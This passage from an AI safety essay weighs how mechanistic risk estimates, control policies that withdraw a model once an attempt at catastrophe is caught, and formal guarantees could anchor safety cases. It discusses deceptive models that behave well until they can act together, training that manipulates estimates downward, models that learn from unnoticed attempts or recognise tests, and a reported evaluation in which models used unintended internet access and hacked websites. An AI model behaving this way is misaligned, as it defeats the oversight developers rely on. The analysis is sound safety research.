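The values of 100 and 1,000 are also limits, not measurements, and the chance that a limit is wrong belongs in the last entry. If the four limits on use, estimator error, shift and detection each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 4%. To keep the last entry at $10^{-4}$, the risk of catastrophe in that case would have to be below 1 in 400.

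Recent experience suggests that flaws are common. METR found the support for one "very low" rating inadequate, although the rating may still be right. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant risks for that model, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. thezvi points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only during a later review.

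As in Ord and colleagues' examples, a better estimate would help little, since even an estimate of zero would leave a total of 1 in 10,000.

### Which claims an estimate could anchor

Other uses of an estimate require much less of it than this budget does, and the least demanding is a rule to stop when the estimate is high. A company could decide in advance not to deploy any model with an estimate above $10^{-12}$ per action until it had found the cause. The estimate could be wrong by a large factor and still be useful, and the rule still works under manipulation because it relies only on high estimates. Detector mistakes could also stop harmless models, but that would cost the company money without endangering anyone.

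Comparing two models is somewhat harder, because the errors have to be similar for both. An estimator that gives values 1,000 times too low for two versions of a model still ranks them correctly, so a company could use it to choose between two training methods. The comparison fails if either method manipulates the estimate by training on it, or if one model's harmful behaviour is triggered by a signal that hardly ever appears in the analysed inputs.

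To cap deployment, a company needs an estimate of roughly the right size. In the example, the total reaches 1 in 1,000 at 4.5 billion actions, so the company could set its cap there. But if training had pushed the estimate down a thousandfold without making the model any safer, the cap should have been 4.5 million. To keep a manipulated estimate from raising the cap, the company must set the cap on other grounds and let the estimate lower it but never raise it. Expanding deployment slowly offers some protection, because developers may see isolated failures become more frequent before many happen at once. Clymer and colleagues warn that slow expansion does not offer this protection against models that behave well until they can all act together.

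An estimate could also be one of several arguments for safety. Suppose the other arguments leave a 1% chance that a model is deceptive. If 99% of benign models and 40% of deceptive ones get low estimates, as in the earlier invented example, a low estimate reduces that chance to 0.4%. If manipulation raises the 40% to 95%, a low estimate reduces the chance only to 0.96%. Even the 0.4% figure assumes that the arguments fail independently. A model that recognises tests might weaken the evidence from its behaviour without affecting the estimate. But if its training also rewarded low estimates, both arguments could fail together.

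The most demanding use is to clear a possibly deceptive model on the estimate alone. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of being deceptive before anyone looks at the estimate, and the company wants a low estimate to reduce this to 1 in 1,000. If 99% of benign models get a low estimate, no more than about 0.9% of deceptive models can get one. Testers could support that rate by checking about 340 deceptive models and finding that none gets a low estimate, which is a lot of work but not unreasonable. The harder problem, as before, is that models trained to be deceptive may not resemble one that became deceptive by accident. This use fails completely if the estimate can be manipulated, because it relies entirely on low readings.

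### Safeguards as an anchor

Companies already have an anchor that needs no tiny probabilities. Clymer and colleagues consider a policy of withdrawing every copy of a model once anyone catches a competent attempt at catastrophe. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developers catch one. If attempts are independent, the chance of this, once attempts begin, is

$$\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{success}) + P(\text{caught})}.$$

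If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught, the model has about a 2% chance of succeeding before it is caught. To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, the company would have to show that the chance that the model makes any attempt during the year is below about 5%. This is far easier to show than a probability of $10^{-18}$ per action, although it gets harder as models become better at avoiding detection. The model might also learn from failed attempts that nobody notices, so Clymer and colleagues suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

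In April, Anthropic similarly divided the risk into the chance that Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and the chance that it would succeed. For the first part, Anthropic relied on the argument that its tests would probably have exposed a model that consistently pursued harmful goals. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned how reliable those tests were, but described them as not yet critical because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That reason will be weaker for more capable models.

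An estimate could add to such a case by supporting the claim that an attempt is unlikely. If the safeguards limit an attempt's chance of success to 2%, the safety claim doesn't have to depend on the estimate alone.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious kind of safety case with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier's result can be anything from no quantitative guarantee to a formal proof. Testing is stronger than no guarantee, and methods that approach the right answer only in the limit are stronger still, though weaker than proof. A mechanistic estimate would fall between testing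 and proof. It could give a number for inputs that no tester can produce, but it wouldn't guarantee that the number is right.

A proof covering every input would remove the estimate, the estimator error and the distribution shift from the worked budget. The total would fall from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 if the chance of a flaw stayed the same. The numerical reduction is small, but the company would no longer have to defend three numbers for which it has little or no evidence. Harm that the specification fails to cover would still count as a flaw.

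The AI-written proofs for 123 software libraries reached the top of the framework's range in 2026, but their world model only has to describe a processor and an operating system. Nobody has a comparable model of the world in which a general assistant gives advice. The framework therefore suits narrow tasks, such as writing code to a specification, much better than it suits the general models in the recent risk reports.

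### A theorem that bounds the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a bound for a program that checks each action just before an AI system takes it. The program has a list of theories about the world and a starting probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule as data come in. It doesn't know which theory, θ*, is the true one. But the chance that the probability of θ* ever falls below δ times its starting value P(θ*) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

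$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \theta^*) \;\le\; \max_{\theta:\; P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \,\ge\, \delta P(\theta^*)} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \theta).$$

In words, the true risk of an action is no higher than the risk under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible enough.

Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the company chooses δ = $10^{-4}$. The program must then consult every theory whose current probability is at least $10^{-7}$. If it blocks any action whose risk is above $10^{-13}$ under at least one of those theories, a billion actions carry a total risk of at most $10^{-4}$. Adding δ brings the bound to 2 in 10,000. The budget needs no allowance for a shift between testing and use, because the program evaluates each action in the situation where it would happen.

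The true theory must be on the list and must start with a reasonable probability. Infra-Bayesian theory is meant to avoid the first assumption. Under a common rule, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts at about $2^{-100}$, or $10^{-30}$. The program would then have to take into account theories with a probability of $10^{-34}$, and almost any useful action would probably be unsafe according to at least one of them. Updating so many theories exactly is also infeasible. If a neural network approximated the result, the company would need evidence about the network's errors, and the safety case would again rest on an estimate without a proof.

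### How near such estimates are

Estimators are far from working on frontier models, as an example from Paul Christiano shows. He can draw mathematics problems at random from a simple distribution, give them to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and measure how often it solves them, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Solving these problems is a common event, while the worked budget needs an estimate for one that happens once in $10^{18}$ actions.

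The Alignment Research Center's most ambitious goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. Christiano gives these goals about a 10% chance, a forecast that depends on two claims. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which for a neural network means training it.

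This is one person's judgement, and he runs the organisation in question, which gives him inside knowledge but also a reason to be hopeful. He thinks success would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a lot. But he also thinks the bet will probably fail, so he expects the Center's work over the next few years to reduce the risk by only a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. If the bet is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

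Even complete success would fill in only some of the entries in the worked budget. The company would still need a detector, a limit on distribution shift and a reason to believe its argument had no serious flaw.

Christiano sees the Center's work mainly as a backup. He gives a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they did, the evidence from behaviour and safeguards that supports today's risk reports would be much weaker. Estimates would then be put to their most demanding use, showing that possibly deceptive models are safe with little support from other arguments.
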